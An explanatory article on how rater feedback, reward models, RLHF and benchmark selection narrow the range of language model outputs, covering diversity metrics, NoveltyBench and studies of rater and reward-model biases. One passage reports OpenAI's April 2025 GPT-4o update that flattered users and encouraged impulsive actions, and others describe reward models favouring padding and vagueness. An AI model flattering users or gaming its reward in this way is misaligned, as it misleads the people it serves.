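# How Rater Feedback and Benchmarks Limit the Range of Language Model Outputs

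## How do ratings and tests come to shape what a model says?

A language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It can in principle produce almost any text, but people using it see only a small part of what it could write, and often the same part repeatedly. Developers contribute to this after the model's initial training by training it further on people's judgements of its responses and by choosing between versions of it based on their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. How much of the sameness these practices explain is disputed. The term "output range" here means the set of responses a model has a non-negligible probability of giving to a prompt, and how evenly the probability is spread across them.

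In an informal check in October 2026, Mikah Sargent, host of the podcast *Hands-On AI*, opened five new chats with OpenAI's GPT-6, without saved memories or custom instructions, and each time asked for a short text to a friend called Sam cancelling dinner that night. According to TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), all five replies contained an apology and a cancellation. Three used the words "I need to cancel dinner tonight", and the other two were identical to each other. None gave Sam a reason or suggested another day, but Sargent had supplied neither. Sargent also asked for the capital of Australia five times and got Canberra each time.

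Sameness is fine in the answer about Canberra but harder to defend in the dinner text, because thousands of different messages would have worked and many would have sounded more like the sender. As TWiT points out, five chats cannot show the cause, but they give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If GPT-6 had spread its replies evenly over a thousand different texts, only about one set of five chats in a hundred would contain a matching pair.

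### A model as a set of probabilities

A model generates its reply to Sam one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time rather than retrieving a stored reply. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response ends. The probability of the whole response, written π(y | x) for response y and prompt x, is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

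A setting called temperature adjusts the odds before the model draws each token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely. At temperature 0.5, for instance, chances of 60% and 40% for two tokens become about 69% and 31%. Training changes the model's underlying probabilities, while temperature only adjusts them as the model writes.

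### One prompt through the pipeline

Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts Astra's training text, from all sources, at more than ten trillion tokens.

A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer a prompt, so its outputs vary widely and many are useless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model named George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that Lambert and colleagues built from Llama 3.1, answered the same prompt in two sentences. Given the dinner prompt, a base model might write the text to Sam, Sam's reply, or a list of similar requests.

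Everything that developers do to the base model afterwards is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or other models write example responses and the base model learns to imitate them. The model still trains by next-token prediction, but it now learns to predict only the response, not the prompt. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o. After SFT, the dinner prompt reliably produces a text to Sam, written in the way the example writers favoured, so the range of outputs can narrow somewhat before anyone has rated anything.

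SFT gives the model responses to copy, with no signal that one response is better than another. For that, developers collect preference data. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt, say a text that opens with an apology (A) and a bare cancellation (B), and marks the better one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

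P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, A) is a single number, the score of response A to that prompt. The logistic function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The calculation can also be reversed. If raters pick the apologetic text six times in ten, the lead that fits their choices is about 0.4. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, because the predictions depend only on differences.

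The scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. For each recorded pair, training lowers the quantity −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), which shrinks as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Developers want a reward model because it can score responses that no rater has seen. InstructGPT's reward model, trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, stood in for human judgement throughout the next stage. The drawback is that the formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around one shared scale.

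The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The aim is to find the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the model writes to them. The score r(x, y) comes from the reward model. π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this stage started, most often the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the new model's own responses. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows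 fast when the new model often writes responses that the reference model would hardly ever write. Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily this movement is penalised.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model gives one particular apologetic text ten times as often as the reference model did. The penalty on that text is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. The score lead of 0.4 that came from raters who split six to four outweighs this penalty.

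Developers keep the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training a model to maximize the reward score without restraint produces bad outputs. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and plausible mathematical reasoning that ends in badly wrong answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the model directly on the recorded pairs. It widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to the reference model. It needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the model doesn't write new responses during training.

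For some prompts, a program can take the rater's place. If the right answer to a question is Canberra, software can compare the model's answer with the stored one and award a point. It can check mathematical results the same way, and it can test code by running it. The Tülu 3 team coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this method in 2024 and applied it to about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the centre of training for its reasoning model R1, then finished with a round that mixed automatic checks with reward models. No such program can certify that a text to Sam is good, but it can verify specific requirements, such as the ones Sargent set in a later trial: fewer than 25 words and no emoji.

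Real pipelines vary in which stages they include and in what order. The developers of two families of open models, OLMo and Apertus, released copies of some of their models after each stage, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to track what changed at each one. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a further alignment stage at the end. One version of OLMo 3 skipped SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) also gives separate test results for the SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning stages. Outsiders can see much less of this process in a commercial model. In the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, but it doesn't name the raters or the reward signals.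 The dinner prompt's path above therefore follows the published recipes, and GPT-6's own path may differ in important ways.

### Feedback changes weights, tests choose versions

Ratings and automatic checks are used to change a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Running one does not change the weights, so benchmarks usually affect a model indirectly, when developers use the scores to decide which training data to keep, which settings to use and which version to release.

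Teams commonly train with several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and keep the version that scores best on a set of tests. Lambert describes laboratories "hillclimbing" on a few chosen benchmarks, making one small improvement after another, and the gains can be large. When the Allen Institute for AI revised only the post-training of its small model OLMoE, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. However, the Olmo 3 team found that most post-training benchmarks for reasoning models have a standard deviation of between 0.25 and 1.5 points even when the test set-up is unchanged, so a small lead may be due to chance.

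Developers also choose between whole versions of a model. If they release the version with the best mathematics score, and it words every cancellation message the same way, the released model will have that habit too, even though no rater or test evaluated those messages. This makes the influence of benchmarks harder to trace than that of ratings, which at least leave a record of what people preferred.

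Ratings and tests both shaped an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so their feedback influenced the model's weights. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

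OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The company's account of the cause of the flattery is tentative and does not separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. Its account of the launch decision is firmer because it records what its own staff considered and chose.

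A benchmark sometimes affects a model by both routes. MATH and GSM8K, two well-known mathematics benchmarks, come with practice questions that developers can use for training. Test questions can also get into training data by accident, so that a test meant only to compare versions changes weights as well. The Tülu 3 team, for example, found questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, in UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference data.

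### In what sense the range is limited

Neither route makes a response impossible. Under the RLHF objective, the best achievable model gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by a positive factor, so whatever the reference model could write keeps some chance above zero. Choosing between versions forbids nothing either, since every candidate is itself a full set of probabilities. (Software that runs a model can discard the least likely tokens before each draw, and that does rule some responses out, but it is a setting and developers can change it.)

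The limit is practical. The model can still produce a response that has become rare, but most people ask only once and are very unlikely to see it. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has about an even chance of appearing at least once in 700 chats, and a 0.5% chance in five.

Changing the prompt changes the probabilities of responses, so it can make other responses more likely. When Sargent added a reason, a tone and an alternative day to the prompt, all three new replies used those details. Sargent then added two sample messages in a clipped, casual style, and the next three replies followed that style. Two of those three were again identical.

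## How is the range of a model's outputs measured?

Sargent's five texts to Sam form ten possible pairs, and one of those pairs matched word for word. A model choosing evenly among ten different texts would produce matches at the same rate on average. But all five texts told Sam the same thing, so counting meanings instead of wordings gives one. Every measure of output range depends on which differences researchers decide matter, and they have decided this in many ways.

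### One set of responses, three counts

Suppose a model answers the same prompt 16 times and a reader sorts the answers by meaning. Twelve share one meaning, two share another, and the last two each have a meaning of their own. The simplest measure of range is the number of distinct meanings, which is 4.

In that count, a meaning that appeared once has the same weight as one that appeared twelve times. Two other measures use each meaning's share of the responses, p. The shares here are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625.

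Hill–Shannon diversity = exp( −Σ p ln p ) = exp(0.82) ≈ 2.3

Collision probability = Σ p² ≈ 0.59, and its inverse is 1 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7

The sum in the first formula is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next answer is. The collision probability is the chance that two answers drawn at random from these shares have the same meaning. Both 2.3 and 1.7 are effective numbers of responses, meaning that a model choosing evenly among that many answers would be equally diverse. Four equally common meanings would score 4 on all three measures.

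The three results differ because the measures weight rare answers differently. Squaring reduces a share of 0.75 to 0.56 but a share of 0.0625 to 0.004, so the most common answer almost entirely determines the collision probability. If the two answers in the second group had differed from each other, the count would rise from 4 to 5 and the Hill–Shannon number from 2.3 to 2.5, but the inverse collision probability would rise only from 1.71 to 1.73.

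Someone collecting ideas from a model may care about the number of distinct ideas, however rare each one is. A teacher who wants to know how likely two students are to hand in the same essay needs the collision probability. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud et al., 2025) uses Hill–Shannon diversity for factual claims because it accounts for how common each claim is and is easy to compare. Doubling the number of equally common claims doubles Hill–Shannon diversity but raises raw entropy by only 0.69 nats.

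### Measures that work directly on the text

Sorting answers by meaning is slow, so most measures start from the text itself. The oldest in common use, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses by the total number of such sequences. It falls as responses get longer, because a writer who keeps going has to reuse words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different words that random drawing would produce, and called the result expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD):

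EAD = N / ( V · [ 1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C ] )

N is the number of different words in the responses, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the correction lowers the divisor only from 400 to 397 for 16 texts of 25 words each, but from 16,000 to about 12,400 for 16 essays of 1,000 words each. Liu and colleagues compared ten ways of generating dialogue and found that the correction raised the rank correlation with people's diversity ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put things in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) On Twitter posts, EAD still fell as length increased.

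Neither version detects paraphrases. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled stories from the Olmo 3 base model and from its "Think" version, trained to reason before answering. EAD rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think version, while a measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Think version's stories were therefore more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Some of the rise in EAD may have occurred because the base model repeated itself within a story, which also lowers EAD.

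Average embedding distance is the measure that fell. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of responses (1 for the same direction, around 0 for unrelated texts), subtract it from 1, and average the results over all pairs. Very different sets of responses can have the same average. A value of 0.5 could come from two equally common, unrelated meanings, or from ten equally common meanings that are each about 0.56 from the others.

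Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of groups, the evenness of the groups and the distance between them, one at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21, did fairly well on simulated data but about half as well on Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. It did better with a different embedding model, so the embeddings are partly at fault. Sets of 10,000 sentences are also very different from 16 replies to one prompt, so the results may not apply to such small sets.

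The Vendi score was one of the better performers. *The Vendi Score* (2022) presents it as an effective number of unique items. The calculation puts the similarities of all pairs of responses into a table, divides each entry by the number of responses, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the table's content divides among independent directions). The score is 1 if all responses are identical and K if there are K wholly unrelated responses. In the 16-response example, if similarity is 1 within a meaning and 0 between meanings, the Vendi score equals the Hill–Shannon number, 2.3.

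Real embeddings rarely give a similarity of 0 for two answers to the same prompt. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured a typical similarity of about 0.7 between distinct ideas. If responses with different meanings have a similarity of 0.7, the same 16 responses get a Vendi score of about 1.6. The score therefore depends heavily on the similarity function used. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of the score that give rare items more or less weight, as the plain count, the Hill–Shannon number and the inverse collision probability do.

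Another approach scores the logical relations between replies. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) compared every pair of replies in both directions, using a model to classify whether one contradicts the other, implies it or does neither. A contradiction adds 1 to the score, an implication subtracts 1, and a neutral result adds nothing. Three replies give six comparisons, so two contradictions, three neutral results and one implication give a score of 1. This works well for opinions and answers to a question, but is less suited to poems or gift ideas, which can be entirely different without contradicting each other.

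In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) use a newer measure that needs neither embeddings nor a contradiction model. They show a base model all but one of the responses and record how well it predicts the last one. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. Random gibberish would score as very diverse, so they multiply the result by a term that falls when individual responses are implausible.

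### Do the measures agree with people?

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduced the test that many later studies use. Crowd workers wrote five replies that differed in content, then picked one and rephrased it five times. Both sets vary in wording, but only the first varies in meaning. For dialogue, the rank correlation with the type of set was 0.34 for distinct-n, 0.59 for the best embedding measure, and 0.63 for ratings by other people. For story endings, the figures were 0.57, 0.77 and 0.85.

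When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature, distinct-n tracked the changes better than human raters did. They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording and has little effect on meaning. In pilot trials, raters gave varied sets lower scores when they were badly written, and struggled with sets of more than ten responses.

Automatic measures have since come close to human raters on this test. A version of Stasaski and Hearst's contradiction score that accounts for the model's confidence reached 0.62 on the dialogue task. Khoriaty and colleagues' measure did somewhat worse than the best embedding measure from 2020, even on its best task. They also found a flaw in part of the benchmark. Many of the low-diversity sets rephrase a dramatic ending, and a base model gives such an ending a lower probability than an ordinary one, however varied the set is.

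The range of ordinary chatbot answers is harder to measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of 25 measures, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers. Whole-response embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with their ratings of shared meaning, and matching the answers sentence by sentence raised this to 0.61. Embedding similarity had almost no correlation (0.14) with ratings of shared form, such as layout and length. These numbers are not directly comparable with Tevet and Berant's, whose workers deliberately wrote sets at two extremes.

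An LLM judge, a language model that rates responses in place of people, can also score how diverse a set of responses is. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.67 between judge scores, embedding measures and word-sequence measures of diversity. The word-sequence measures were already near their maximum for sets that the judge scored 2 or 3 on its five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising at higher scores. Word-sequence measures can therefore detect near-total repetition but can't distinguish moderate from wide variety.

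### One prompt, many prompts, many models

All the measures so far can be applied to different collections of text. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) distinguishes per-input diversity, the variety among several responses to one prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among single responses to different prompts. Much early work on dialogue measured only across-input diversity. A model can score well on this measure even if it gives the same reply to every user who sends the same prompt, because different prompts are about different subjects. It can also score badly if it opens every reply with the same phrase.

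A pool of models can produce varied outputs because each model's answers vary or because the models differ from one another. If ten models each always give a different answer from the others, each has an effective number of 1, but the pool has an effective number of 10. Ten copies of a single model that chooses evenly among those ten answers also have a pooled effective number of 10, but each copy has an effective number of 10 on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report variety within each model, between the models' average responses, and in the whole pool.

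### Equal samples, equal settings

The number of distinct answers grows with the number of samples. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing in 16 responses and an 80% chance in 160. The collision probability depends less on sample size, because answers too rare to appear in a small sample contribute almost nothing to it.

Models also have to be sampled at the same temperature to isolate the effect of training on the weights. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from every model at temperature 0.6, although Olmo 3's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model therefore probably looks narrower than it would at its recommended temperature.

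Response length can distort other measures besides distinct-n. A longer response has room for more claims, so a model that writes at length may look more knowledgeable or more varied than one that writes briefly. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a prompt in five ways to get more varied metaphors, the typical response length ranged from 0.74 to 3 times the original. The wording with the largest gain in variety produced the shortest responses, so they could rule out length as the explanation for the gains.

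Even equal sample sizes can be unfair when many answers are rare. Sixteen responses may reveal nearly everything a repetitive model would say and only a small part of what a varied one would, so the comparison understates the gap between them. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and Wright and colleagues borrowed their solution. It begins with an estimate of coverage, the share of a model's future answers that would fall into meanings already seen:

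coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) · (n − 1)f₁ / ( (n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂ )

Here n is the sample size, f₁ the number of meanings seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The example with counts of 12, 2, 1 and 1 has f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, which gives a coverage of 88%. If a second model's 16 responses contain eight meanings seen once and four seen twice, its coverage is 53%. Rarefaction means randomly discarding responses from the first model's sample until its coverage is also about 53%, then comparing the two diversity scores. Wright and colleagues did this with individual claims, cutting each model's sample on a topic to the lowest coverage of any model.

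### What should a score be compared with?

An effective number of 2.3 can only be called high or low by comparison with something else. Karouzos and colleagues compare post-trained models with their base model, which shows what post-training changed. But a base model's variety includes wrong answers and text that ignores the prompt, so a lower number after post-training isn't necessarily worse.

Another option is to compare the similarity of responses to the same prompt with that of responses to unrelated prompts. Jiang and colleagues did this in the 2025 study that introduced the term "Artificial Hivemind", and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed many of the same responses. They found that answers to unrelated prompts had a typical similarity of only 0.11, which any two on-topic answers would exceed. Of the same-prompt pairs that expressed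 different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all same-prompt pairs did, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that model outputs still need to be compared with people's answers to the same prompts. They tried this in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Human text also varies as a standard. *SlopBench* (2026), which counts surface signs of repetitive AI writing, found that every model was more diverse than the human reference texts, whereas earlier work that compared newer models with older ones had found diversity falling. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that models covered a narrower range of teaching practices than human-written material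 that was itself limited. Asking the models for variety raised their diversity scores but also pushed them further towards practices they already overused.

For factual topics, Wright and colleagues used the first 40 pages of a Google search as their baseline. This reflects what a person might read instead of asking a model, though a search engine's ranking has its own biases.

When the target population is known, the collision ratio gives a direct comparison. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it as

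R = collision probability of the model / collision probability of the target population

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as diverse as the population, and a ratio of 2 means that it has half as many effective answers. If people split evenly among the four meanings in the 16-response example, their collision probability would be 0.25 and the model's ratio would be 0.59 / 0.25, or about 2.3. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they replaced exact matches with a measure of similar program structure, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. A model with a ratio of 1 may still give different answers from people, because the ratio only compares how often answers match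 within each group.

### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) turned several of these choices into a standard test. It has 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and 1,000 of them come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1. Two answers count as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

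A small classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs of answers labelled by this rule, sorts each model's ten answers into groups. The main score is the number of groups. Among the 20 models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7.

A second score, utility, takes quality into account. It imagines a user who asks for another answer with probability 0.8 each time, and gives credit only for answers that are new:

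utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) · Σ 0.8^(i−1) · uᵢ

The sum runs over the ten answers, and uᵢ is a reward model's rating of answer i on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.2. Llama 3.2 1B gave varied answers but scored only 2.8 because many of them were poor. Google's small Gemma 2 2B scored 4.6.

Eight of the authors also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o replies printed in the paper recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly would also keep naming the same car. The benchmark doesn't settle whether a model should resemble one consistent adviser or a crowd.

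NoveltyBench's weak point is its classifier, which agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix. Khoriaty and colleagues object that if a new measure matches NoveltyBench's groups, it may only be reproducing the classifier's mistakes.

Researchers were still using NoveltyBench in 2026, often together with Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues' set of open-ended prompts. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides NoveltyBench's group count by the number of samples and also reports embedding similarity. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench scores and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how varied its outputs are.

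*AlienBench* (2026) adapts a 1994 psychology experiment on imagining alien creatures, and scores how far each creature departs from familiar features. All ten models outscored the 100 human participants under the same prompt. The score doesn't measure the range of a model's outputs, though, because a model could score high by describing the same strange creature every time.

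## Which features of a response do raters and reward models favour?

A preference record shows which response a rater chose, but usually not why. Raters who prefer an apologetic text cancelling on Sam to a bare cancellation may like the apology, the extra length or the familiar wording. To separate these reasons, researchers look for features that winning responses share. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for extracting these features automatically. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten features, such as several paragraphs under headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely used datasets. If a few features predict many choices, a model can raise its score on very different prompts by making the same few changes.

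### Typicality bias

The feature that bears most directly on output range is how conventional a text is. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters tend to prefer the more conventional of two equally good texts, and they call this tendency typicality bias. (The title refers to a prompting method that they propose as a remedy.) They write the score that raters' choices imply as

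r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log b(y | x) + noise(x)

Here q(x, y) is how well response y does the task in prompt x, and b(y | x) is the probability that a base model gives that response. This probability stands in for typicality because base models learn from ordinary text. The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when raters compare two responses to the same prompt. The weight α sets the strength of the bias. Suppose two texts to Sam are equally good, but a base model gives the first twice the probability of the second. If α were 0.5, the first would score 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, higher, and raters would pick it 59% of the time.

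Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite four findings from psychology in support. People come to like things they have encountered often (the mere-exposure effect), and they overrate whatever comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic). They also judge text that is easy to process as truer and better, and examine information less critically when it fits what they already expect. These findings make the bias plausible, but none comes from studies of raters comparing chatbot responses.

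For direct evidence, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted weight on this log-probability, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. With the Llama estimate, a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. When the team used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness statistically, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

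However, the fitted weights can't be used directly in the equation, because the equation uses the log-probability of the whole response and the regression uses the average per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The regression therefore shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. This matters when calculating how much training on such a reward sharpens a model's probabilities.

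In an appendix, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred response was also the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. Across five base models, the rates were between 51.6% and 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The rates were lowest for TL;DR, a set of summaries compared by people, and 51.6% is within sampling error of no bias. The pairs weren't matched for correctness, so the preferred responses may simply have been more accurate. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so the result for that dataset isn't evidence of a human bias.

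### What else could likelihood measure?

Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, relevance or grammar, and a base model will often give a higher probability to the one that is better in these respects. Raters who rewarded those qualities would produce a positive α even if they had no preference for conventional responses. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence and verbosity, but the regression includes neither.

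Length could mislead in the same way. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) first measured how predictable short stories were without giving the model the writing prompt. The one-word story "Silence" came out as very improbable, at about one chance in 500 per token, because the model had no context for the opening word and there were no later, more predictable words to offset it. They corrected this by placing the prompt before each story. Even with a prompt, later words have more context than earlier ones and tend to be easier to predict, so longer responses can look more typical, and raters who liked length would seem to like typicality.

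Quality also does not rise steadily with likelihood. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. The most likely text can be dull, and the least likely is often garbled. The positive slope in HelpSteer could therefore come mostly from raters rejecting garbled responses, or from raters choosing the more familiar of two good ones, and the regression does not show which. The difference matters because training on the second preference would remove good answers instead of bad ones.

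Some evidence suggests that people favour predictable text less than language models do. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which Laurito and colleagues had people and language models choose between human-written and model-written product descriptions. Five models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, but people picked them only 36% of the time. Model-written prose is usually easy for other models to predict, so if people strongly preferred predictable text, they should have picked GPT-4's descriptions more often. The descriptions may also have differed in other ways, and preferences about product descriptions may not carry over to chatbot answers.

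Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether post-training gives a model this preference for predictable stories. They compared copies of two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from successive training stages. Each copy judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family, and the analysis controlled for length. When the models were asked which story was better, the best estimates put every trained copy's shift towards the more predictable story below one percentage point. A shift of about five points is still possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training did make the models' judgements more sensitive to story length and to the order of the two stories.

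These were small models acting as judges, not reward models fitted to human choices, so the result doesn't contradict HelpSteer. Overall, the evidence for typicality bias is uneven. There is good evidence that likelihood predicts helpfulness ratings even after accounting for correctness, but much weaker evidence that this happens because raters prefer conventional text.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

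An experiment can isolate a feature more cleanly than a regression on existing pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The team compared the last two versions, so side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the winner. Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs.

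People chose the longer version in 34% of pairs, while the reward models on average gave it the higher score in 60%. For jargon, the figures were 21% and 48%. The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. They chose the more structured version about 90% of the time, as did people. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of comparisons.

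With only 100 pairs per feature, each human percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points. The vagueness figures need extra caution because the questions were technical and three of the paper's authors judged the answers. They knew what the study was about and may have been less tolerant of vague answers than ordinary users would be.

Ordinary preference data does not show the same dislike of added length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that longer responses were slightly more likely to win, and that winning responses had a slightly warmer tone. The results probably differ because longer answers in ordinary data often include more information, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which produces padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that part of the link between length and reward reflects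 real content, and that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A reward model that learns to favour length from informative answers may then reward padding just as much.

### How a small preference grows in the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on their rewritten pairs. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but that ratio leaves out the signs. On average, the features made a response slightly less attractive to people and noticeably more attractive to the reward model.

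To look for the source, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork training data. When only one of the two responses was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. They treat these labels as human choices, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues classify Skywork's labels as partly human and partly automatic, so some of the imbalance may have come from other models.

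A reward model can turn a modest imbalance in raters' choices into a fixed rule, even if it learns the data perfectly. Suppose raters compare a list with another response that is otherwise equally good, and pick the list 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list's score is then about 0.64 higher. The reward model therefore scores the list higher every time, although more than a third of raters' choices went the other way. Later training then pushes towards lists on every prompt where that lead applies.

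Jargon doesn't fit this account. The reward models chose it in 48% of the rewritten pairs, slightly less often than it had won in their training data, but more than twice as often as the people in the experiment did. The reward models may not have amplified any preference in that data, which didn't contain the dislike of needless jargon that raters showed when the rest of the answer stayed the same.

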